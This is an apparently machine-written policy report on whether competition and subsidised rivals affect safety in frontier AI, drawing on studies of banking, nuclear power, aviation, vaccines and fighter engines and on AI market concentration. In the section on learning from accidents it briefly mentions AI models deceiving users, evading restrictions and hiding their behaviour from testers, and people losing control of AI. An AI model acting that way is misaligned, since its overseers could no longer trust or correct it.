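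Scientists seem to race harder than the rewards justify. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in the same database in which the losing team had finished its work before the winner published. The loser's paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner's, but the biologists they surveyed expected it to receive 59 per cent fewer. The biologists also thought a team that had submitted a paper had a 27 per cent chance of losing the race before publication, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an average loss of 16 per cent of citations using the biologists' estimates, and 0.6 per cent using the data.

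Better information about what second place is worth could therefore make scientists less hasty. Rewarding second place would help too, and some journals now consider a paper for a limited time after a rival has published the same result.

### Bank deregulation in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. In the 1980s they began to admit these banks, at different times and often from only a few states at first. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used these differences to study 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. It assumed that banks expand most easily into nearby areas. When California admitted banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in the north. Comparing banks in the same state and year makes it less likely that something else,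 such as a local recession, explains the result.

Jiang, Levine and Lin measured risk from the banks' share prices. When a bank went from the 25th percentile of competition to the 75th, the volatility of its shares and its average loss on the worst days both rose by about 50 per cent. Its profits fell, and so did its "charter value", which is what its right to stay in business is worth. A bank with a low charter value has less to lose by taking risks. Banks under more competition also lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well, and earned more from activities other than lending. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), the published version of the paper, reached the same conclusion.

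Share prices can be volatile without banks failing, and earlier research cited by Jiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found fewer bad loans after states opened their banking markets. In theory, competition can make banks safer by lowering interest rates on loans, which attracts safer borrowers. Jiang and colleagues' study has the better design because it compares banks within a state, but the question isn't settled. Jayaratne and Strahan also found that banking became more concentrated after states removed the barriers, so the HHI can be a poor measure of how much competition firms face.

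Competition also seems to have made banks more honest. *Competition and Bank Opacity* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2016) used the same method and found that banks facing more competition manipulated their provisions for bad loans less and had to correct their accounts less often. One possible reason competition had the opposite effect in New York is that the drivers there wanted false results, whereas a bank's investors want accurate ones. AI developers might publish more candid safety reports if large customers or investors demanded them.

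### Nuclear power and airlines

Beginning in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that the utilities kept. She found that the reactors became safer and generated more electricity after they were sold.

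In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman says only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. She argues that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid incidents. A likely explanation is that a reactor in such a market earns nothing while it is shut down, whereas a regulated utility could still recover many of its costs.

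*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a critique of this line of research, reanalyses unplanned emergency shutdowns, a common measure of reactor safety. After correcting what its authors consider errors of data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So there is better evidence that safety held steady than that it improved. The result may also depend on the country. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied the reliability of reactors around the world, which is related to their safety but not the same thing. The study found that the effect of electricity reform on reliability varied widely, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

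The sales added no reactors, and no owner could win a prize by being first. They are therefore better evidence on whether profit-seeking companies can run a dangerous technology safely than on what happens when another rival joins.

The evidence on airlines is less precise. Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied the possible effects of deregulation on nuclear safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, which appears to cover the same study, says that American airlines and railways had better long-term safety records after deregulation. But better aircraft and equipment could have produced much of that improvement anyway. The researchers also warned that rapid change can create safety problems, especially during the transition, and that staff cuts and financial pressure can damage a company's safety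 culture.

A before-and-after comparison of a whole industry also cannot show whether airlines that are short of money have more accidents than profitable ones. Knowing this would help more in deciding whether to subsidise a weak AI developer, which may also be short of money.

### Four conditions that affect safety

Four differences between these industries may help explain the results: who can see the quality of the work, who bears the losses from a failure, whether a regulator can stop operations, and how much of the reward goes to whoever is first.

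| Industry | Who sees quality | Who pays for a failure | Can a regulator stop operations? | Reward for being first | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | Mainly the mechanic | People who breathe the air | Yes, but it rarely does | None | More cheating |
| Structural biology | Other specialists, after publication | Mostly later researchers | No | Moderate | Faster, worse work |
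| Banking | Investors and examiners, in part | Shareholders, then often the public | Yes | Small | More risk, more honest accounts |
| Nuclear power | Operators and safety inspectors | The owner for a shutdown, largely the public for a disaster | Yes | None | Safety held steady or improved |
| Airlines | Airlines and safety inspectors | Passengers and the airline | Yes | Small | Better long-term record |

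Five industries are too few to separate the effects of the four conditions, and the studies measured very different things. But the power to stop operations was not enough to prevent harm, which occurred even though New York could close testing stations and bank regulators could close banks. Harm also did not require a prize for being first, since neither the stations nor the banks were racing for one. Nuclear plants were closely inspected, their regulator could shut them down, and their owners lost money whenever they stopped.

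### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI most resembles emissions testing in how visible quality is, because customers cannot easily tell whether a model is dangerous. The problem is worse in AI in one respect, because a developer may not know that its own model is dangerous, whereas a mechanic who cheats on a test knows that the car should have failed.

Nuclear power is the industry closest to AI in how much an accident could cost. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), American law at the time required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. A severe accident could cost the public far more than that, as could an AI catastrophe. But a reactor's owner also loses money from small failures, because they stop the plant, while an AI developer that releases a model despite a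 worrying test result may lose nothing.

A government could make small failures expensive for AI developers too, by requiring them to withdraw a model after a serious incident until they find the cause. For a company that earns $20 billion a year from one model, a month's suspension would cost about $1.7 billion in sales. Developers might hide incidents to avoid this, so the rule would need outside monitoring and protection for employees who report them.

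American regulators have less power over AI than over reactors. They require a licence to operate a reactor but not to train a frontier model. The White House Accord is voluntary, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

Of the industries studied, science is the most similar to AI development in how it rewards being first. Biologists cut corners even though the loser of a race got 44 per cent of the two teams' citations. They believed the loser would get only about 29 per cent. In Gan's main scenario, two labs compete for a prize worth three times a lab's ordinary business, and the loser gets only 20 per cent of their combined value. If that is roughly right, AI developers have a stronger reason to hurry than biologists do. But Gan assumed the size of the prize, and AI developers could overestimate it, as the biologists did.

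On these comparisons, frontier AI has more in common with the industries where competition did harm than with nuclear power. Tests that are hard to cheat and a regulator with the power to suspend a model would make AI more like nuclear power, so it would be safer for governments to introduce them before subsidising a new rival.

### Learning from accidents

The comparison fails in one important way, because all of these industries could survive their accidents and learn from them. Scientists eventually corrected most of the poor protein structures, at about $120,000 for each new experiment. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, regulators, plant operators and independent commissions held formal reviews, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. But people in other countries often responded that they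 did not build their reactors that way.

If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no chance to review the failure and improve the next system. The statistics also mostly measure small failures, and a developer could reduce these while the chance of a catastrophe rose. For instance, researchers can count emergency shutdowns at nuclear reactors, but meltdowns are too rare for them to tell whether the sale of a reactor changed the likelihood of one.

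AI developers have smaller incidents to learn from, such as a model deceiving a user or evading a restriction. These are most useful if the same weakness would later cause a larger failure, and may be much less so if the danger appears only once a model is capable enough to hide its behaviour from its testers.

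## Case histories: governments that paid for a second supplier

Airliners, cargo rockets, vaccines and fighter engines are so expensive to develop that few companies will try without help or a promised customer. That makes them better comparisons for frontier AI than garages or local banks. In all four industries, governments deliberately paid for more than one supplier.

### Airbus

In 1970 a group of European governments set up Airbus to compete with the American makers of large airliners. The American makers at one time held 85 per cent of the market, according to the Lexington Institute's *European Aircraft Subsidies*, which is hostile to the policy. The governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, which were loans covering part of the cost of developing an aircraft. Airbus repaid each loan as it sold the planes, and repaid less if the model sold badly.

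The United States and Europe never agreed on how much launch aid was worth to Airbus. Flight International reports an American estimate that Airbus received $15 billion in launch aid and saved more than $100 billion in commercial borrowing costs. The Europeans answered that Airbus had repaid over €7 billion since 1992, 40 per cent more than it received in that time. A loan can be a large subsidy even if the borrower repays it. For example, if Airbus borrowed $1 billion and repaid it after 15 years without interest, it would have owed about $3.2 billion to a bank charging 8 per cent a year.

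The subsidies lowered prices for airlines. Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* estimates that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after a 1992 agreement limited subsidies on both sides. It also predicted that the Airbus A380, a very large airliner, could reduce the Boeing 747's share of the long-range wide-body market by up to 14.8 percentage points, and would take even more from Airbus's own models. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, after delivering about 250.

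Airbus did not leave the industry with more firms. Lockheed gave up airliners in the 1980s and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving Airbus and Boeing as the two large makers. If they split the market equally, its concentration index (HHI) would be 5,000. The Lexington Institute blames the subsidies for the American exits, but Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had also hurt each other by building similar three-engined jets for the same airlines. Boeing might therefore have ended up as the only large maker if Airbus had not existed.

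The World Trade Organization ruled that both Airbus and Boeing had received illegal subsidies. By Boeing's account in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2011), these came to more than $20 billion for Airbus and at most $2.7 billion for Boeing. After another ruling against Airbus, an analyst told Avionics Magazine (2016) that "nothing much" would come of it. Tariffs did follow and lasted until a truce in 2021, but Airbus kept its place in the market.

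The dispute over support continues. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank announced a $3.4 billion loan to Airbus for research and development. The American trade representative said in October that the loan put the truce at risk, according to dpa-AFX's *US-EU Trade Deal At Risk Over EIB Loan To Airbus* (2026). The European Union rejects his claim that the loan distorts trade, as Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026) reports. Airbus could presumably have survived without government help at some point in those 56 years, but nothing forced its governments to determine when.

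### The 737 MAX

A strong Airbus put Boeing under pressure. In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which burned less fuel than existing airliners of its size, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s. Two 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

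The House Transportation Committee (2020) listed production pressure as one of the five themes of its inquiry. Its findings, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, describe "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. The committee's *Final Committee Report* also has a chapter on pilot training. Boeing had aimed to let pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training, which made the plane cheaper for airlines to adopt.

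The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, was meant to protect Boeing's customers, but it was too weak. Its managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing employees also did some of the certification work.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company with a close rival economising on safety, as the race models predict. It is still one example, and the committee's staff could not observe how Boeing would have behaved without Airbus. A Boeing monopoly would have had less reason to hurry, but airlines would also have had no other supplier after the crashes. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, while the A320 family, which did not share its flaw, kept flying. Having more than one regulator also helped, because China's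 grounded the plane two days before the FAA did.

### NASA's cargo flights

NASA needed a new way to supply the International Space Station once the space shuttle retired. In 2006 it offered fixed sums to two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, to develop rockets and cargo spacecraft. It paid them in instalments as they reached agreed milestones, and they had to raise the rest themselves. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise its share, so NASA ended that agreement in 2007, after paying about $32 million of a promised $207 million. It then brought in Orbital Sciences instead.

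NASA combined these development agreements with fixed-price contracts for deliveries, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. In 2008 it ordered 12 flights from SpaceX for about $1.6 billion and 8 from Orbital for about $1.9 billion, SpaceRef reported. Each company promised to deliver at least 20 tonnes, so SpaceX charged about $80 million a tonne and Orbital about $95 million. NASA therefore paid about $300 million more for having a second supplier than it would have if SpaceX had been able to carry everything at its own price.

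Both companies fell behind schedule. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2011 that the project had recently received another $300 million for work to reduce risk. The government responded to delays by paying for more caution, which is a useful precedent for AI. Each spacecraft also needed NASA's approval before it could approach the station. *Life after COTS*, in The Space Review, reports that both companies completed the development programme.

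Having a second supplier soon proved useful. An Orbital rocket exploded in October 2014, and SpaceX kept the station supplied until one of its own rockets broke up in June 2015. Orbital resumed deliveries before SpaceX did by launching its spacecraft on a third company's rocket.

In the wider launch market, SpaceX used its new rocket to win commercial and military customers, and by 2024 it was making about half of the world's orbital launches, while Orbital found few customers for its rocket besides NASA. Orbital's rocket also depended on a Ukrainian-built first stage and Russian engines, which became unavailable after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 Orbital's successor, Northrop Grumman, began launching its cargo spacecraft on SpaceX's rockets. NASA still had two spacecraft suppliers, but a fault in SpaceX's rocket could now stop both. Similarly, an independent AI developer that a government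 subsidizes to compete with a rival could end up renting computing power from that rival.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2020 it had backed six candidates and committed about $18 billion. Moderna received nearly $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses, while Pfizer paid for its own development and had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses that depended on regulatory approval.

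The programme chose two candidates from each of three vaccine technologies, in case a whole technology failed. If each candidate had a 40 per cent chance of working and the six were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 95 per cent (1 − 0.6⁶). That chance would fall to 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³) if the two vaccines in each pair always succeeded or failed together. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022. The other two never reached American patients outside trials.

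The government got vaccines sooner mainly by taking financial risks. Companies made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and the government would have borne much of the loss if the vaccines had failed. The companies still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. In October 2020, despite resistance from the White House, the FDA also asked for safety data covering at least two months after the last dose for half the participants. Every company faced the same requirement, so none could get ahead by skipping it. The requirement resembles the common rule in Gan's model, although it set a minimum amount of evidence rather than a limit on speed.

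Having several vaccines also helped when one ran into problems. In April 2021 regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of a rare clotting disorder that the trials had been too small to confirm, and the country could rely on the other two. But the suppliers were not fully independent. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca had used the same contractor's factory in Baltimore, where workers contaminated one company's vaccine with the other's ingredients and ruined about 15 million doses.

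Federal purchases of COVID-19 vaccines largely ended in 2023. Johnson & Johnson had left the American market by then, and Novavax, the maker of the fourth vaccine, had warned investors that it might not survive. Pfizer and Moderna kept most of the sales. This did little harm, because the government had needed several suppliers only for the emergency. But a government that wants a lasting check on a dominant AI developer would have to keep paying the developer's competitors.

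A more basic difference from AI is that the programme needed only one good vaccine to succeed, and the FDA could keep bad ones off the market, whereas one bad AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Two makers of fighter engines

In the late 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine wore out quickly and sometimes stalled in flight. When it stalled, the pilot had to shut it down and restart it, which was especially dangerous in the single-engined F-16. Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* reports that Pratt & Whitney had met the Air Force's specifications and would fix the faults only if the Air Force paid in full.

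In 1979 the Air Force gave General Electric (GE) a $79.7 million contract to develop an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's engine. GE adapted an engine it had designed for a bomber, so development cost the Air Force about $330 million in total, instead of the $1.5 billion it would have expected to pay for a new design. Pratt & Whitney lobbied Congress to stop the funding, but Camm thinks this backfired by strengthening support for GE inside the Air Force. Pratt & Whitney then offered an improved engine.

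The Air Force split its 1985 fighter engine order, buying 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. This cost more than giving the whole order to either company, according to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). In return, the Air Force expected lower prices later, more responsive contractors, more wartime production capacity, and protection if one factory stopped production.

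Both new engines were much more reliable than the old one:

| | Old Pratt & Whitney engine | GE engine | New Pratt & Whitney engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls needing a restart, per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Hours of maintenance per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles of use | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

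Camm took these figures from a 1986 source. The engines were only just reaching squadrons that year, so the figures probably come mostly from tests.

Competition was only one of the causes. During the 1970s the Air Force had begun testing engines on the ground by running them through simulated missions for as long as they were supposed to last in service. Its old test for approving production took only 150 hours. The Air Force was also paying Pratt & Whitney already to make the existing engine more durable. The new tests would have exposed a weak engine from any manufacturer, and the Air Force had good reason to apply them strictly because its own pilots would fly the planes.

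The Air Force also required warranties, which made each company reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. Participants told Camm that the warranties didn't change the designs but did make the offers easier to compare. A government could ask AI developers for similar guarantees about minor incidents, though no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

People still disagree about the savings. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2007), testimony for GAO, cites Air Force figures for the first four years that show savings of nearly 30 per cent on purchases and about 21 per cent over the engines' lifetime. The figures compare actual costs with an earlier forecast, which may have been too high. Camm adds that GE's production costs fell by a quarter because other military orders used many of the same parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* argues that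 the main goal was reliability rather than savings.

The Air Force kept both suppliers in business by adjusting their shares each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, GE's share of the competitive orders fell from 75 per cent in 1985 to 36 per cent in 1990, and over those six years GE sold 795 engines and Pratt & Whitney 769. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration for these orders was therefore about 5,000, down from 10,000 under the monopoly. Both companies continued to compete for foreign sales.

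A second supplier may build the same design as the first. Sullivan describes how the Navy later hired Pratt & Whitney to build a GE engine to GE's drawings. The contractors became somewhat more responsive, but less so than under the Air Force's competition. The arrangement could protect the Navy against a strike at one factory, but any design flaw would have been in both companies' engines. Two AI developers that adapt the same base model are in much the same position.

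### The second engine that failed

The United States tried again in the 1990s with two of the same companies, and this time it failed. Congress told the Pentagon to develop an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's engine for the F-35 fighter, and GE and Rolls-Royce got the work. Congress had provided about $2.5 billion by 2009, and finishing the engine would have cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The Pentagon tried to cancel it every year from 2007, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. GE and Rolls-Royce gave up that December with the engine almost 80 per cent complete, having worked on it for 15 years without selling one.

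The expected savings were in dispute from the start. Sullivan put the remaining cost of a single-supplier programme at $53.4 billion. A second supplier would add $4.5 billion if the two split the orders equally, or $3.6 billion if one of them got 70 per cent. An equal split would cost more because neither factory would make enough engines to learn quickly how to cut costs. Competition would have to save 12.3 per cent to recover the $4.5 billion. Dividing $4.5 billion by $53.4 billion gives only 8.4 per cent, but the required saving is higher because the government would pay the extra costs years before it saw most of the savings.

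Sullivan thought savings of 12.3 per cent were realistic. The Institute for Defense Analyses used the same data but calculated that competition would have to cut purchase costs by an "unrealistic" 40 per cent, or by 18 per cent if the companies also competed for maintenance.

The buyer also could not easily give both suppliers enough orders to continue. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that hardly any customer would buy both engines. The Navy and Marine Corps wanted only one because their ships had little room for spare parts, so only the Air Force's orders were open to competition. There was also no crisis to sustain political support. Pratt & Whitney's new engine had run over budget and failed some tests, but pilots were not flying an engine they distrusted.

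Supporters of a second engine had warned that a single fault could ground every F-35. In July 2014, with the second engine already cancelled, the Pentagon grounded the fleet for nearly two weeks after an engine fire. This showed that the risk was real, though such a short grounding in peacetime does not prove that the second engine was worth several billion dollars.

### How the cases compare with AI

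| Case | How long support lasted | Could the buyer's orders keep both suppliers alive? | Who could stop unsafe products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | More than 50 years, with new loans still in dispute | No, airlines around the world decided | Aviation regulators, but the FAA relied heavily on Boeing |
| NASA cargo | About 7 years of development money, then orders | Yes for spacecraft, no for rockets | NASA |
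| COVID-19 vaccines | About 3 years | Yes, until federal purchases ended | The FDA |
| Fighter engines | About 6 years of main development, then orders | Yes | The Air Force |
| F-35 second engine | 15 years, without a sale | Only the Air Force's orders were open to competition | The armed forces |

Support lasted the shortest time where the government was the main customer. The market for frontier AI is more like the market for airliners, because private customers make most of the purchases and a government cannot divide their orders to keep a weaker developer in business. In the earlier example with six AI developers, each had a sixth of its sales revenue left after other costs to pay its fixed costs, and fell $1.2 billion a year short. To close that gap for one developer through purchases alone, a government would have to buy about $7 billion more from it each year. By comparison, NASA's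 two original cargo contracts totaled $3.5 billion over several years.

Forethought's advice to buy AI for critical systems from several providers is therefore easier to follow for specialised military software than for general-purpose models. The Air Force could support two engine makers because nobody else was buying engines for its fighters. A military contract might likewise keep a second supplier of drone software in business, but it would not necessarily pay for a frontier training run.

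The worst safety result came in the case where the regulator relied on the company it was supposed to check. The FDA held to its standard under political pressure, and the Air Force and NASA had their own pilots and space station to protect. A government that buys AI would have a similar reason to test the systems it uses, but less reason to worry about harm to people in other countries.

### What four successes cannot prove

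All four main cases produced at least one working new supplier, which is partly why people still write about them. These would be the famous cases whether governments had succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts or 4 of 40, so they don't show how often the approach works. To estimate the chance of success, someone would need to list every attempt before knowing how it turned out, including those that ended quietly, such as Rocketplane Kistler's.

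The F-35 engine is a useful check on the 1980s case because the two had much in common, but money and technical skill were not enough the second time. The 1980s competition also had a cheap starting point in GE's bomber engine, and a customer angry enough with its supplier to defend the programme for years. A subsidised AI developer would have no cheap starting point unless it built on another developer's model, which would reduce its independence somewhat.

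## How concentrated AI development is, and what public programmes have changed

Frontier AI depends on a chain of suppliers. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, cloud companies rent computing power to model developers, and other businesses build applications on the models. Estimates of market share come from different years and places, so they allow only a rough comparison of these layers:

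| Layer | Leading firms' shares | Points they contribute to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2023 | Nvidia 80–95% | 6,400–9,025 |
| Cloud computing in Britain, 2025 | Amazon and Microsoft 30–40% each | 1,800–3,200 |
| Models sold to businesses, 2023 | OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 12%, Google 7% | 2,693 |
| Models sold to businesses, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |

Sitaraman and Narechania give the chip figure. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated the cloud shares, and Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated the model shares.

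According to Menlo's figures, Anthropic overtook OpenAI within two years, yet the three companies' contribution to the HHI barely changed. The leader can therefore change even in a highly concentrated market. The figures cover only sales to businesses, and OpenAI is much stronger among consumers because of ChatGPT.

Nvidia has more competition than it did in 2023, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and AMD sells a rival processor. But most of these companies rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their best chips, and TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuits from one Dutch company, ASML. The application layer has thousands of firms and is the least concentrated, but it matters least for catastrophic risk because most of those firms use models built by others.

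### The argument that frontier models tend towards monopoly

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. For example, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on training and $20 a year on serving each customer would have an average cost of $120 per customer with 10 million customers and $30 with 100 million. A small newcomer could not match the larger developer's price.

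Vipra and Korinek gave several other reasons for concentration. One model can do many jobs, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries. Large technology companies hold most of the private data, experienced researchers are scarce, and developers have become more secretive about their methods. Users' conversations also help a developer improve its model, though Vipra and Korinek considered this a minor advantage. They expected fierce competition behind the frontier, because more engineers can build those models and they cost less to train.

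They recognised the dangers of racing, of relying on a single model, and of a very large company, which may gain influence over its regulator. They recommended keeping the market open to challengers and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. They count the duplicated cost of a second developer training a similar model as waste, though someone who wants protection against a takeover would see it as necessary for having a rival.

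According to Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023. It has not become a monopolist, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since built models close to the frontier with mainly private money. Vipra and Korinek also made a milder prediction than monopoly, which has been more accurate, that there would be a small number of leaders with many competitors behind them.

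One likely reason is that sales have grown along with training costs. In the simple fixed-cost model described earlier, the number of firms a market can support depends on the ratio of sales to fixed costs, so if both rise tenfold, the number stays the same. Serving customers has also become more expensive, because many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer. If each customer in the example cost $100 a year to serve instead of $20, the small developer's average cost would be $200 and the large one's $110. The large developer's average cost would then be 45 per cent lower than the small one's, instead of 75 per cent lower.

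These conditions could change. Vipra and Korinek thought that a company that had invested heavily enough could keep its lead for a long time if models learned to improve themselves. Forethought expects something similar once AI takes over AI research. The changes of leader since 2023 are weak evidence about what would happen in either case.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. A lag that short would limit how much power a company could gain by keeping its model to itself. It would also give governments only about three months to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone could download a model that has it.

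The lag may have grown since then. In October 2026, South Korean vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that frontier AI progress had sped up after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April and that the gap had widened, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*. He was defending a request for more money, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Europe's main challenger is the French company Mistral, which announced a trillion-parameter model in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights that month, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. France's public investment bank owns a small part of Mistral, but private investors supplied most of its money.

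### Rivals with the same backers

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies that had invested in leading AI laboratories: Microsoft in OpenAI and Inflection, Google's parent company in Anthropic, and Nvidia in Inflection and Cohere. The ties have multiplied since. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

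OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard and train their own base models, but they now share an investor, a cloud supplier and a chip supplier. Microsoft could put pressure on both at once, though it controls neither and so could not give them orders. One government has authority over all three companies.

These ties help explain why newcomers can enter the model layer but not the layers beneath it. A new developer can rent a data centre, hire people from its rivals and learn from published research. Its suppliers have good reason to help, because they earn money whichever developer wins, and having several large customers makes them less dependent on any one. A new chip company has no similar help, and it needs years of design work, production capacity at a heavily booked factory, and customers willing to rewrite software they built for Nvidia's chips.

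Competition between model developers depends partly on suppliers choosing to support it. Competition also increases demand for chips, so a government that funds another developer usually sends much of the money to chip suppliers, the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has run the most direct test of public support for several developers. In June 2025 its government began a contest to build home-grown models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams, lent them computing power and planned to eliminate them in rounds until two were left.

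The contest also had a strict rule on independence. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because it had fine-tuned foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. A second team, NC AI, also left. The government then invited companies to fill the vacant place, but Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined to try again. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes a start-up official who said that running the large consortium the contest required was a heavy burden for a small firm.

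A start-up called Motif Technologies took the place, and its model soon scored highest in the contest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. That score ranked Motif tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The government eliminated Motif from the contest in August.

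Officials said that Motif's model was less usable than the others. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*), and experts and users awarded 60. If the ministry scaled the index score to 25 points, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth 4 points. This weighting makes sense for a government that wants Korean businesses to adopt the models. A government that wanted a check on a dominant American developer would care much more about capability, and would probably have kept Motif.

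The three remaining teams are getting more computing power for the second half of 2026. An official valued it at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for the six months, based on what the government would pay to rent the chips. That is about $7 an hour per chip if each team has 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 processors.

Ryu said in August that the gap between the Korean teams and the world's best had narrowed since January, but in October he said it had widened since April. The two periods largely overlap, so the statements are hard to reconcile unless he was comparing the teams with different models each time. The ministry said about ten experts had already told it in May and June that the country needed investment on a completely different scale.

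The South Korean government has proposed a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won (83 per cent) would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and the other 800 billion won would pay for training data. Participating companies must match the public investment. The stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, which is less ambitious than matching the best American ones.

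The ministry expects to choose one lead developer by tender, perhaps in February 2027, and to begin in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The original contest will choose its two finalists at about the same time (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Within two years, South Korea went from supporting five developers to planning to put most of its money into one. It would own part of that developer, because it is buying shares instead of giving a grant. That may be the only affordable way to approach the frontier, but a partly state-owned developer is a weaker check on the government.

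### Europe's single winner

The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered a single project up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year to train an open model with at least 400 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In June, the Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium's model must cover all 24 official EU languages.

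The model is a big step up in size for a public European project. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes a consortium that trained a 9-billion-parameter model and then began one with 32 billion. But the computing power in EUROPA's prize is modest. A new supercomputer in Finland costs €387.8 million, according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. If each of the twelve shared supercomputers had cost that much and lasted five years, the prize would be worth about €23 million, excluding electricity and staff.

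aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* reports that Mistral, by comparison, borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Even if the shared supercomputers held 100,000 equally good chips, EUROPA's share would be 2,500. The newsletter also warns that Europe has no fallback if the consortium fails, because no other project received the prize.

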